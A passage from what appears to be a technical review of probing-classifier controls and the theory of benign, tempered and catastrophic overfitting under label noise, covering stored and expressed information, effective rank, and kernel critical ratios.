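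Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a vector stands for, and that the probe uses this. High accuracy on random tags shows only that a probe could have memorised words, not how much of its accuracy on the real task came from doing so.

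### Objections to penalising memorisation

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) question whether probes should be penalised for memorising, since knowing a language includes knowing many individual words. The ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at look-up, even when look-up is the right way to do the real task.

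Pimentel and colleagues would choose the most accurate probe, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the representation carries about the property. But, as they point out, a model such as BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors. The vectors then carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the model. Most researchers presumably want to know how easily a readout can extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues agree that this is worth measuring but do not define it.

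Preferring simple probes also leads to an absurd result. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that if simplicity is all that counts, the best representation for such tasks is a one-hot code, which gives each word its own coordinate and contains no grammar. They recommend reporting both accuracy and complexity for a range of probes. One of their complexity measures is a probe's training accuracy on shuffled labels, which is Zhang and colleagues' test applied to a readout.

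Accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's control task depends on the representation as well as the probe, although they designed the task so that only the probe could learn it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by replacing the weights of the language model GPT-2 with random ones. Accuracy on the random tags fell from 49% to 36% for a linear probe and from 70% to 46% for one with hidden layers. A third method, which trains a short prefix to the model's input instead of a separate readout, fell from 74% to 8%. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, the linear probe's accuracy on random tags also varied with the representation, from 71% on ELMo's first layer to 65% on its second. Low selectivity can therefore result from a representation that makes words easy to identify, as well as from a probe that is too flexible.

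### Controls in current probe studies

Such controls are now routine, and they sometimes change a conclusion. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes with a hidden layer on six language models and counted an answer as correct if it was among a probe's top ten. Probes for an object's typical colour scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on words not seen in training, but control probes trained on shuffled answers scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There are so few common colours that a probe can succeed by always listing them, so Nadaf rejected all six apparent successes. By contrast, a probe for a word's first letter scored 0.91 on one model, while its control scored 0.35.

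Many studies use a weaker control, which shuffles labels between individual examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses probes to sort prompts into three classes by the state of the evidence in them. Shuffling reduced accuracy from between 0.69 and 0.91 to 0.33, the chance level for three classes. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), on image generators, shuffles labels separately within the training and test data, and chance accuracy is again the expected result. This control can expose a leak between the two sets or a shortcut like the one with colours. But it cannot measure how much a probe memorises, because a probe that had memorised every shuffled training label would still be at chance on new examples. Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this problem by keeping each word's random tag the same in both sets. When labels are shuffled between examples instead, measuring memorisation requires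 reporting accuracy on the shuffled training labels.

A good control also preserves any shortcut the researcher suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning succeed when patched back into the model. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading the position alone. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their counterparts trained on the shuffled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a classifier that sees only short strings of characters from the text, to check how well a probe could do without the language model.

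*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how language models count characters, argues that control tasks do not apply to this problem, because knowing which word a vector stands for gives a probe no basis for the count. The argument holds only if the test words are new to the probe, since it could recall the counts of words it saw in training. Belinkov (2021) noted in *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to properties of whole sentences.

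Even when a probe passes a control, the model may not use the information the probe decodes. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe after the model is finished, so the probe's success shows only a correlation between the representation and the property.

A control with random labels also does not show that the probe measures the intended property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example in which T is the property of interest, N is another attribute, and each equals 0 or 1. A readout that outputs T and one that outputs T + 0.5N both score every positive case above every negative one, so both look perfect, but the second also responds to N. In one experiment, Klein trained linear readouts to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, with 90% of the surgeons male and 90% of the nurses female. Of these readouts, 65 were statistically as accurate as the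 best one. Changing only the gender in a biography shifted their scores by 9% to 42% of the average difference between the two professions. A random-label control would not reveal this, because gender does not help to predict random labels. When Klein balanced the training data so that gender and profession were unrelated, the net shift mostly disappeared.

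## Noise that is stored and noise that reaches new predictions

Random-label tests measure how well a readout can memorise, but not how much the memorised labels affect its predictions on new inputs. That effect can vary widely among models that fit every wrong label in a training set.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by the limit their expected risk approaches as the training set grows on a fixed task. Overfitting is *benign* if the risk falls to the Bayes risk, *tempered* if it settles between the Bayes risk and the error of random guessing, and *catastrophic* if it ends at the level of guessing. In regression, where error has no upper limit, catastrophic means the risk grows without bound.

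The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered, and its error settles at 18% when 10% of labels are flipped. Kernel regression with the common Gaussian kernel and no ridge penalty is catastrophic. A vote over all training examples, suitably weighted by distance, is benign. All three methods have zero training error.

Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) proved in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* that the weighted vote can fall into any of the three classes. Each training example votes for its own label with weight 1/r^β, where r is its distance from the new input. At a training input, r is zero for that example and its vote outweighs all others, so the method interpolates for every positive β. With d input dimensions, the i-th nearest example lies at a distance roughly proportional to i^(1/d), so its weight is roughly proportional to i^(−β/d). The table shows the consequences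 for a million training examples.

| Exponent β | Relative weights of the nearest examples | Weight held by the nearest 1,000 | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d | 1, 0.25, 0.11, … | 99.9% | tempered |
| d | 1, 0.50, 0.33, … | 52% | benign |
| d/2 | 1, 0.71, 0.58, … | 3% | catastrophic |

At β = 2d, the nearest example holds about 61% of the weight, so the method behaves much like the nearest-neighbour rule and copies wrong labels. At β = d, the weight is spread over enough examples that individual wrong labels cancel out, but the fraction held by examples beyond any fixed distance still shrinks to zero as the data grow. At β = d/2, distant examples dominate and the prediction does not follow the local pattern.

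Barzilai and colleagues define "catastrophic" slightly differently, as the case where, for some true rule, the error stays above a fixed level however rare the wrong labels are. They changed the definition because the original can class a model as tempered even if it gives every new input the same label.

Image networks trained until they interpolate appear to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained one to distinguish animals from vehicles after flipping a share of the labels. Its error on clean test labels rose with that share, and larger training sets did not remove the effect. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, examined where such errors occur. They labelled photographs as animals or objects and changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object", which made 3% of all labels wrong. The trained network called about 30% of new cats objects, whereas the best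 predictor would call every cat an animal. It rarely misclassified other animals, although it was never given separate labels for cats and dogs.

### What every interpolating model stores

Nikolaou separates what a model retains of its training labels from what reaches its predictions on new inputs. He measures both as entropy, in bits. An event with probability p has entropy

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

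which is 0 if the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. In his example with one informative feature, labels flip with probability 0.2 on half of the inputs and 0.1 on the other half. The label noise H(Y|X), the entropy of the label Y once the input X is known, is the average of h(0.2) = 0.722 and h(0.1) = 0.469, or 0.595 bits per example.

Let W be the trained model, and Xⁿ and Yⁿ the n training inputs and labels. The *stored information* is

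I(W; Yⁿ | Xⁿ) = H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ) − H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ, W).

The first term, n·H(Y|X), is the number of bits needed to write down the labels for someone who has the inputs and knows the true rule and its flip rates. The second is the number still needed once that person also has the model. An interpolating model reproduces every label when run on the training inputs, so the second term is zero. Every interpolating model therefore stores exactly n·H(Y|X) bits of label noise. With 4,096 examples, that is about 2,440 bits.

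Nikolaou's five learners fall slightly short of exact interpolation because the training set contains about 16 pairs of identical inputs, some with conflicting labels. At a training error of 0.0011, his general bound still implies that each learner stores more than about 2,390 bits of information.

Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) first gave an inequality of this kind in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, where they aimed to reduce storage. The thesis *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) describes the resulting method, in which a second network with no access to the labels predicts the gradients that train the classifier. This makes training more robust to wrong labels, but a classifier that stores less information than the label noise contains cannot fit all its labels. Storage therefore distinguishes models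 that interpolate from models that don't, but it cannot rank the models that interpolate.

### Why bounds on stored information cannot separate them

Some generalisation bounds use the information I(W; S) that a model contains about its whole training sample S. For error rates, a standard bound by Xu and Raginsky (2017) is

expected generalisation gap ≤ √( I(W; S) / 2n ),

with information in natural units (one bit is 0.693 of them). An interpolating model in the example has I(W; S) of at least 0.413n, so the bound is at least 0.45 however much data there is. The true gaps are about 0.15 for the best of the five learners and 0.28 for the worst. A model may also store information about its training inputs, but this only loosens the bound.

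A later refinement trains the model on one example from each pair in a set and measures how much information the model contains about which one was used. This *conditional mutual information* is always finite and often gives tighter bounds. But they are still bounds on the generalisation gap, which for an interpolating model in the example is at least the Bayes risk of 0.15. The bounds must therefore be at least 0.15 even if the learner has no excess risk. They can differ between learners, but they do not separate errors that a better model would avoid from unavoidable ones.

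### Expressed information

To measure what reaches new predictions, Nikolaou fixes a new input x and considers retraining the learner many times, each time on a fresh sample with fresh label noise. The *expressed information* V(x) is the entropy of the predictions at x. V(x) is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction. With two classes, it is 0.47 bits if one sample in ten leads to the other class and 1 bit if the predictions split evenly.

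| Learner | Source of a new input's prediction | V (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | majority among examples with the same informative feature | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | average of many trees | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | sum of many small trees | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | label of the closest example | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | label at the end of one branch | 0.660 | 0.131 |

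The memorise-and-smooth learner uses its look-up table only for training inputs. For all other inputs it takes a vote among about 512 examples, so a few wrong labels rarely change its prediction. Its small excess risk comes mainly from the 0.8% of new inputs that match a training input. This learner proves that a model can store all the noise while letting almost none of it affect new predictions. It does not prove that ordinary training finds such a model, because Nikolaou told the learner which feature matters. The minimum-norm readout in the earlier ten-input example behaved similarly because it fitted the wrong label mostly with a private weight. Whether such readouts do this in general depends on properties of the features, such as their effective rank.

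The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input a single noisy label, so its V approaches the label noise of 0.595 bits as data grow. The measured value of 0.642 bits is higher because V also includes the effect of which inputs the sample contained. For learners that use random numbers in training, it also includes the effect of the random seed. V can therefore be above zero even when every label is correct, and only part of it is expressed noise.

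More data reduced V towards zero for the forest but not for the nearest-neighbour rule or the tree. For a neural network with 512 hidden units, trained to interpolate, V rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits and excess risk rose from 0.051 to 0.075 as the number of examples grew from 256 to 4,096.

### Two sources of excess risk

For two classes, V and excess risk are connected by an exact formula. Let η(x) be the probability that the label of x is 1, and let π(x) be the share of retrained models that depart from the most frequent prediction at x. V(x) is the entropy h(π(x)), so either quantity determines the other. Then

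excess risk = average over x of |2η(x) − 1| · e(x),

where e(x) is π(x) if the most frequent prediction is the likelier class, and 1 − π(x) if it is not.

The factor |2η(x) − 1| is how much the probability of error rises when a model predicts the less likely class. If 20% of labels are flipped, the likelier class matches the label 80% of the time and the other class 20%, so the factor is 0.6. Suppose one in ten retrained models disagrees with the most frequent prediction. If that prediction is correct, the learner's excess risk at x is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, all of it due to expression. If it is wrong, which Nikolaou calls *modal bias*, the excess risk is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and more variation between models would lower it. With more than two classes, upper and lower bounds replace the exact formula.

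In the example, the tree's V of 0.660 bits corresponds to a departure rate of about 17%. Multiplying this rate by 0.7, the average error added per departure, gives 0.12, close to the measured 0.131. The estimate differs from the measurement because V averages over inputs with different departure rates. Modal bias was negligible for every interpolating learner at this noise level.

Across 120 combinations of learner, sample size and noise rate, V had a rank correlation of 0.96 with excess risk, while training error had a rank correlation of 0.14. Given the formula, the high correlation mainly confirms that modal bias was small in this task.

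The formula also explains why the forest does much better than a single tree. If each of 25 independently trained models departs from the most frequent prediction 20% of the time, their majority vote departs from it less than 0.1% of the time. Averaging removes expression quickly, but it leaves modal bias in place because it does not change the most frequent prediction. The gain is smaller in a real forest because the trees share one training set.

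Nikolaou restates the three classes in these terms. In benign overfitting, both V and modal bias vanish as data grow. In tempered overfitting, only modal bias vanishes, and in catastrophic overfitting it persists. His third class differs from the one Mallinar and colleagues defined. A learner whose predictions were close to coin tosses, with the correct class only slightly more frequent, would be catastrophic by their definition but tempered by his.

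### Variance and disagreement

V measures a known quantity on a new scale. For numerical predictions, the matching decomposition is the familiar split into squared bias and variance. For two classes, π(x) is already a standard definition of a classifier's variance, and two independently trained models disagree at x with probability 2π(1 − π). V, variance and disagreement therefore increase and decrease together at any given input. V is useful because it has the same unit as storage.

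Researchers have studied disagreement between classifiers as a possible way to estimate test error without labels. Nakkiran and Bansal found that two interpolating classifiers trained on separate data disagree about as often as each is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same when two networks shared a training set and differed only in their random seeds. They proved that the disagreement rate and test error are equal on average if the collection of trained networks is calibrated, meaning roughly that a class chosen by 80% of the networks is correct 80% of the time. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows, which is when the estimate matters most, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels.

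Nikolaou shows that disagreement measures excess risk and matches the total error only for some learners. He measured it in his example, where the Bayes risk is 0.15:

| Learner | Test error | Disagreement, separate samples | Disagreement, same sample, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.150 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Random forest | 0.154 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.080 |
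| Nearest neighbour | 0.273 | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.280 | 0.306 | 0.103 |

As the training data grows, the rate at which two nearest-neighbour models trained on separate samples disagree approaches the rate at which either one mispredicts fresh labels, because each prediction is a noisy label copied from a similar input. Two forests almost always agree with each other, but both miss about 15% of the labels because no model can predict which labels were flipped. Comparing models that differ only in their random seed can completely hide the noise in their predictions. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule uses no random numbers, so changing the seed doesn't change its predictions.

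The equality between error and disagreement that Jiang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 also suggests that real networks have some modal bias. Few CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, so a network's error on the dataset is probably almost all excess risk. If the most frequent prediction were always correct, the error would be about π and the disagreement nearly twice that for small π. Equal rates therefore imply that the most frequent prediction is wrong on some images.

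### Choosing a model without held-out labels

If modal bias is negligible, the learner with the lowest V should usually have the lowest excess risk. Nikolaou estimates V by training one copy of each candidate on each half of a single dataset, then comparing the two copies' predictions on unlabelled inputs. With two copies, each input adds a fixed amount to the estimate if they disagree and nothing if they agree, so choosing the candidate with the lowest estimate means choosing the one whose copies disagree least often.

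The halves must not overlap. In five-fold cross-validation, each example is used to train four of the five models. Near a mislabelled example, the four nearest-neighbour models trained on it would all predict its wrong label, and their agreement would hide the noise.

Nikolaou tested the method on 15 datasets of at most 2,000 examples each, with three kinds of added label noise and five random seeds, for 225 cases in total. In the class-dependent cases, labels flipped more often in one direction than in the other. All six candidates were flexible enough to interpolate. *Regret* is the chosen candidate's test error minus the best candidate's, in percentage points. Computing time is relative to ordinary validation on a held-out fifth of the data.

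| Selection method | Held-out labels | Cost | Regret, all cases | Regret, class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out fifth | yes | 1.00 | 1.36 | 2.18 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | yes | 1.24 | 0.98 | 1.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | yes | 4.99 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Lowest V, two halves | no | 1.25 | 0.55 | 1.21 |
| Lowest V, five overlapping folds | no | 5.05 | 1.01 | 2.29 |
| V with consensus, two halves | no | 2.39 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

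Choosing a candidate at random gives a regret of 8.5 points. The two-halves method matches five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation, and it chose the best candidate in 181 of the 225 cases. A criterion based on conditional mutual information, computed from the same two fits, had a regret of 0.80. The consensus method estimates a candidate's modal bias by its disagreement with a vote among 19 models. Nikolaou has not tested any of these methods on large networks, and the evidence of modal bias in image networks is a reason for caution there.

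Class-dependent noise creates a bias that all candidates share. In the two-class datasets, the noise changed 40% of class 0 labels to 1, but only 5% of class 1 labels to 0. The noisy label is therefore more likely to be 1 than 0 whenever the true probability of class 1 exceeds 18%, so a model that learns the noisy data well predicts class 1 far too often. Its predictions may still vary little between samples, so V can be low despite this error, and validation on equally noisy labels does not reveal it either.

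V also fails when some candidates are too rigid for the task. A model that always predicts the same class has a V of zero, however bad it is. When Nikolaou widened the choice to 19 candidates, including simple and strongly regularised ones, the regret of the two-halves method rose to 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation. Regression has a related problem, where interpolation does not keep bias small. Among twelve interpolating regression methods, the lowest-variance rule almost always selected a weighted average of 25 neighbours, which had the least variance and the most bias.

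Nikolaou tried to exclude rigid models by keeping only candidates that fitted at least 99% of their training labels. The filter reduced the regret only to 4.6 points, because it removed the best of the 19 candidates in 85% of cases. The best candidate was usually a regularised model that left many of the wrong labels unfitted.

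## Which features make fitted noise harmless

The ten-input example gave each input its own coordinate, but features computed from real inputs may not. If the features are fixed, we can still calculate how much harm the fitted noise does. The harm depends on how the features' variance is spread across directions and on whether the useful signal lies in the directions with high variance.

### Effective rank

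Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution predicts nearly as well as the best linear rule. Each label is a number, equal to the best linear prediction plus noise of variance σ². Rotate the features so that they are uncorrelated, and let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … be the variances along the new directions. The directions beyond the k strongest have two *effective ranks*:

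r_k = ( Σ_{i>k} λ_i ) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = ( Σ_{i>k} λ_i )² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i²

Both r_k and R_k are counts of the remaining directions, and they are lower when the variances are uneven. If p directions remain, both equal p when all the variances are the same and are close to 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least b·n, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant greater than 1. The first k* directions are the strong ones, and the rest are weak. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the fitted noise adds an expected squared error on new inputs of order

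σ² ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} ).

This is both an upper and a lower bound, up to constant factors. If k* is a larger fraction of n, the excess error is at least a fixed fraction of σ², whatever the true rule is.

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The term n/R_{k*} comes from the weak directions. If there are p weak directions, each with variance w, and p is much larger than n, then the weak parts of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about pw. To fit an amount of noise ε_i in one label, the readout gives that example a coefficient of about ε_i/(pw). The overlap between a new input's weak part and that of a training input is random, with variance pw². Together, the n training examples therefore add about n · σ²/(pw)² · pw² = σ²n/p to the expected squared error. The variance w cancels, so only the number of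 weak directions matters here.

With 1,000 examples and 10 strong directions, the formula gives the following values:

| Weak directions | k*/n | n/R_{k*} | Error from fitted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 with equal variance | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 0.02σ² |
| 2,000 with equal variance | 0.01 | 0.50 | about 0.51σ² |
| 100,000, of which 100 hold half the variance | 0.11 | 0.01 | about 0.12σ² |

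In the last row, the 100 larger directions differ too much in size from the others to help make fitted noise harmless, so they count as strong and k* rises to 110.

The constants matter when there are few weak directions. For Gaussian features, p equal directions on their own add exactly σ²n/(p − n − 1) to the error on average. With 1,000 examples, that is 0.0101σ² for 100,000 directions, which matches the formula, but 1.00σ² for 2,000, which is twice the formula's value. A readout with twice as many features as examples can therefore fit every label and still have an expected error twice the unavoidable error. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that the directions unimportant for prediction must greatly outnumber the examples.

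### What weak directions do to the signal

Weak directions also weaken the readout's grip on the true rule, as large private coordinates did in the ten-input example. If T is the total variance of the weak directions, the weight on a strong direction with variance λ_i shrinks by a factor of roughly

λ_i / (λ_i + T/n).

This agrees with the bounds that Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, proved for the error in the signal. The fit entirely misses any part of the true rule that lies in the weak directions, so all of that part's variance becomes error.

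The original theorem uses a cruder condition for keeping the signal. It requires r_0/n to be small, where r_0 is the total variance of all directions divided by the variance of the strongest. Suppose the 10 strong directions have variance 1 and the 100,000 weak ones have variance 0.0001 each. Then the total variance of the weak directions, T, is 10, r_0/n is 0.02 and the signal weights shrink by about 1%. If the weak directions instead have variance 0.01 each, T is 1,000, r_0/n is about 1 and the signal weights fall by half. The fitted noise is no more harmful than before, but the smaller signal weights make numerical predictions poor. Classification could still work.

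The shrinkage can also be understood as the effect of a ridge penalty of size T, because the weak directions add approximately T times the identity matrix to ΦΦᵀ. Tsigler and Bartlett show that if the variances drop sharply after a few strong directions and then stay flat, adding an explicit penalty to this built-in one may not help. When the noise is low, a slightly negative penalty can even help, because it undoes part of the shrinkage.

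*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) compares interpolation only with the best ridge penalty on the same features. It finds that interpolation is nearly as good if R_k is large relative to n for some small k, whether or not the tuned readout can learn the target. Features can therefore make fitted noise harmless in this sense even if they are useless for the task.

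### How special such features are

There must be many weak directions with fairly even variances, but their total variance must stay small compared with n. For a fixed, infinite list of directions, both conditions are hard to meet at once. If λ_k falls like 1/k², then r_k is about k, so k* grows in proportion to n and the error added by the fitted noise never vanishes. Among variances of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), Bartlett and colleagues proved that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1.

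Even then, fitting the noise may be benign only in a rather weak sense. With α = 1 and β = 2, both k*/n and n/R_{k*} fall like 1/ln n. Ignoring constants, 1/ln n is 0.14 for a thousand examples and 0.07 for a million, so a thousandfold increase in data only halves the error added by fitting the noise.

Overfitting can be benign under much broader conditions when the number of features is finite but grows with the sample size n. Suppose the feature variances fall exponentially, and a little independent noise of equal variance is added to each of p coordinates. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n, and the total added variance grows more slowly than n without being exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the typical case. The noise added to the features makes noise in the labels less harmful because it gives each input something like its own coordinate.

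Their proof assumes that the rotated features are independent, which is false for the kernels that approximate very wide networks. Tsigler and Bartlett removed this assumption from their upper bounds. The bounds still require the weak parts of different inputs to be nearly perpendicular and of similar length, or a ridge penalty large enough to compensate when they are not.

### When the inputs have a fixed dimension

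In many problems, the number of measurements per input stays fixed as examples are added, so the training points become denser. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* that, in a broad range of such cases, predicting with the smoothest surface through these points does not limit the harm from wrong labels, despite the common hope that it would.

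The theorem measures roughness with a Sobolev norm, which combines the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to order m. Each size is an average of q-th powers, so q = 2 gives the usual squared size. The theorem covers values of m between d/q and 1.5d/q, where d is the input dimension. For three-dimensional inputs and q = 2, this means m = 2, so the norm includes derivatives up to the second. With high probability, every function that fits all the noisy labels, and whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible for such a fit, has an excess risk above a fixed positive constant, however large the dataset is.

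The argument is geometric:

1. Placing a narrow bump at each training point gives one function that fits all the labels. Its norm puts an upper limit on the smallest norm.
2. A fixed share of the training points have badly wrong labels and are not unusually close to their neighbours.
3. A function whose norm respects the limit cannot get from a wrong label back to a good prediction too quickly. It stays wrong over a distance comparable to the gap between neighbouring points.

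A million points in a unit cube are about 0.01 apart, so each wrong label spoils a region with a volume of around one millionth. If 100,000 labels are wrong, the spoiled regions together fill around a tenth of the cube. If the dataset grows and the same proportion of labels is wrong, each region shrinks but their number grows in proportion, so they still fill about the same share of the cube.

Rougher functions can overfit benignly despite the negative theorem. In the three-dimensional case, the minimum error the theorem guarantees falls with the sixth power of the permitted norm, so allowing twice the smallest norm divides it by 64. The distance-weighted vote with exponent β = d, described earlier, is benign in a fixed dimension because each training label has an extremely narrow spike of influence. Karhadkar and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Haas and colleagues that kernel interpolation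 can reach the Bayes risk with a suitable kernel width. The theorem therefore rules out this kind of smoothness as a general explanation for benign overfitting, but it does not rule out benign overfitting in low dimensions.

### How strong the signal must be in a small network

High-dimensional inputs have room for private directions, but the signal must still be strong enough to influence training more than they do. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, by Karhadkar, George and colleagues, makes this precise for a two-layer network. Each d-dimensional input is the sum of a shared signal direction, whose sign gives the class, and random noise perpendicular to it. The signal makes up a share γ of the input's expected squared length. Of the n training labels, k are flipped. Gradient descent trains only the hidden layer, and it stops once every training score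 has the same sign as its given label and a magnitude of at least 1.

If d is at least a constant multiple of n and the flipped labels are a small enough share of the total, there are two proven outcomes:

- If γ is at least of order 1/k, the network fits every label, and its error on clean new examples is at most exp(−C·d/k) for some constant C.
- If γ is at most of order 1/d, the network also fits every label, but its error is at least 1/8.

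Small weights again explain the difference. Using the signal to fit the clean labels takes a squared weight of about 1/γ. Fitting k flipped labels through their private noise takes a squared weight of order k, whether or not the solution uses the signal. When 1/γ is no larger than k, using the signal takes no more squared weight than fitting the flipped labels, and a solution with nearly minimal weights has to use it. The weights that store the flipped labels then typically shift a new input's score by about √(k/d), which is rarely enough to outweigh the signal.

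For 1,000 examples, 50 flipped labels and 5,000 dimensions, the thresholds are on the order of 2% and 0.02% of the squared length. The theorems do not cover the range between them or specify the constants. If the share of flipped labels stays constant, their number k grows with the number of examples n, so the bound on the error approaches zero only if the dimension grows faster than n.

Earlier proofs for such networks required nearly perpendicular inputs, which takes an input dimension of order n² ln n for n examples, or about seven million for 1,000. Karhadkar and colleagues need a dimension that is only a multiple of n. They show that the length of the trained weight vector is within a constant factor of that of the shortest linear classifier that fits the data, and they derive their other results from this bound. The mechanism is therefore close to that of a linear readout, even though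 the hidden layer is trained.

### A rule with exceptions

The results so far concern whether interpolation does little harm. A stricter question is whether it can be the best available choice, so that leaving some wrong labels unfitted gains nothing. The Rules-and-Facts model, whose capacity thresholds appeared earlier, is simple enough for this question to have an exact answer.

Farné and colleagues draw inputs x with d independent Gaussian entries. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a rule, the sign of w⋆ · x for some unknown vector w⋆. Otherwise the label is random, with both signs equally likely. Half of the random labels agree with the rule by chance, so ε = 0.1 means that 5% of labels contradict it. The random labels stand for facts that no rule predicts, such as the names of capital cities. During training they are ordinary label noise, but the model is also scored on whether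 it reproduces them.

The learner is a readout on a kernel K(ρ), where ρ = x · x′/d measures how similar two inputs are. In high dimensions, two different inputs have a ρ close to zero, so only the value and slope of K at zero matter. An input compared with itself has ρ = 1. Apart from a constant that does not affect the limiting errors, the matrix of similarities between training inputs is therefore approximately

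μ₁² · (x_i · x_j)/d + μ⋆² · (1 if i = j, otherwise 0),

with μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0). These are the shared and private parts mentioned earlier. The shared part can learn the rule, and the private part, which acts like private coordinates of size μ⋆, can store exceptions. A new input receives only the shared part. Many different kernels have the same two numbers, and in this limit they make the same errors.

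For a very wide layer of random ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, μ₁ is 0.5 and μ⋆ is about 0.301.

### The critical ratio

How large should the private part be? Let g = w⋆ · x/√d, which has a standard Gaussian distribution. The average of |g| is √(2/π), so the best linear prediction of the label is a·g with

a = (1 − ε) √(2/π).

The label is y = a·g + ξ, where the remainder ξ is uncorrelated with g and has variance 1 − a². ξ is noise to a predictor that can only be linear on new inputs. Some of it comes from the random labels. The rest remains even when ε is zero, because a straight line cannot reproduce the jump from −1 to +1.

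Fitting the kernel with a ridge penalty λ gives the same predictions on new inputs as ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty (μ⋆² + λ)/μ₁². The private part and the explicit penalty simply add up. For a linear rule with random weights, the best ridge penalty is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance, which here is

(1 − a²)/a² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

If the private part alone supplies this penalty, λ can be zero and the model can interpolate at no cost. That happens at the *critical ratio*

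μ₁/μ⋆ = [ π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1 ]^(−1/2).

For other kernels, the best non-negative penalty makes up any shortfall:

λ = max{ μ₁² ( π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1 ) − μ⋆², 0 }.

At ε = 0.1, the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.939 and the critical value of μ₁/μ⋆ is 1.032. Farné and colleagues express μ₁/μ⋆ as an angle, arctan(μ₁/μ⋆), whose critical value is 0.801 radians. The ReLU kernel is above the critical value, with a ratio of 1.66 and an angle of 1.03 radians. Its best penalty is 0.25 × 0.939 − 0.091, or about 0.144.

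The values in the table come from the model's formulas, with 2.22 examples per input dimension and again ε = 0.1. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−η(1 − ρ)), and a larger η makes it narrower. "Rule error" is the share of new inputs on which the model disagrees with the rule.

| Kernel | μ₁/μ⋆ | Rule error when fitting every label | Best penalty | Rule error at best penalty | Random labels reproduced at best penalty |
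|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no private part | infinite | cannot fit them all | 0.939 | 20.8% | 76% |
| Random S-shaped (erf) units | 3.25 | 22.1% | 0.358 | 20.8% | 83% |
| Random ReLU units | 1.66 | 21.2% | 0.144 | 20.8% | 99% |
| Gaussian, η = 1.205 | 1.03 | 20.8% | 0 | 20.8% | 100% |
| Gaussian, η = 3 | 0.43 | 22.0% | 0 | 22.0% | 100% |

The Bayes-optimal predictor, which is given the data-generating process but not w⋆, has a rule error of 20.1%. Every kernel at or above the critical ratio reaches 20.8% with the right penalty, but above the ratio that penalty stops the model from fitting some of the exceptions. Below the ratio, the private part already acts as too large a penalty, so the readout shrinks the rule too much and learns it less well than it could. The critical ratio is the only one at which the same predictor has both the lowest error in the family and a perfect fit.

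Fitting every random label lowers the ReLU kernel's test accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, and with the penalty that gives the best test accuracy, the kernel still reproduces 99% of those labels. The trade-off between generalising and memorising is much sharper for the linear readout, which has no component specific to each training example that could fit the noise.

### When to stop training

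Early stopping, which ends training before the model has fitted all its labels, is the other common defence against noise. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, followed the same model through training without a penalty. They asked this question because large image networks had predicted best only after fitting all their random labels.

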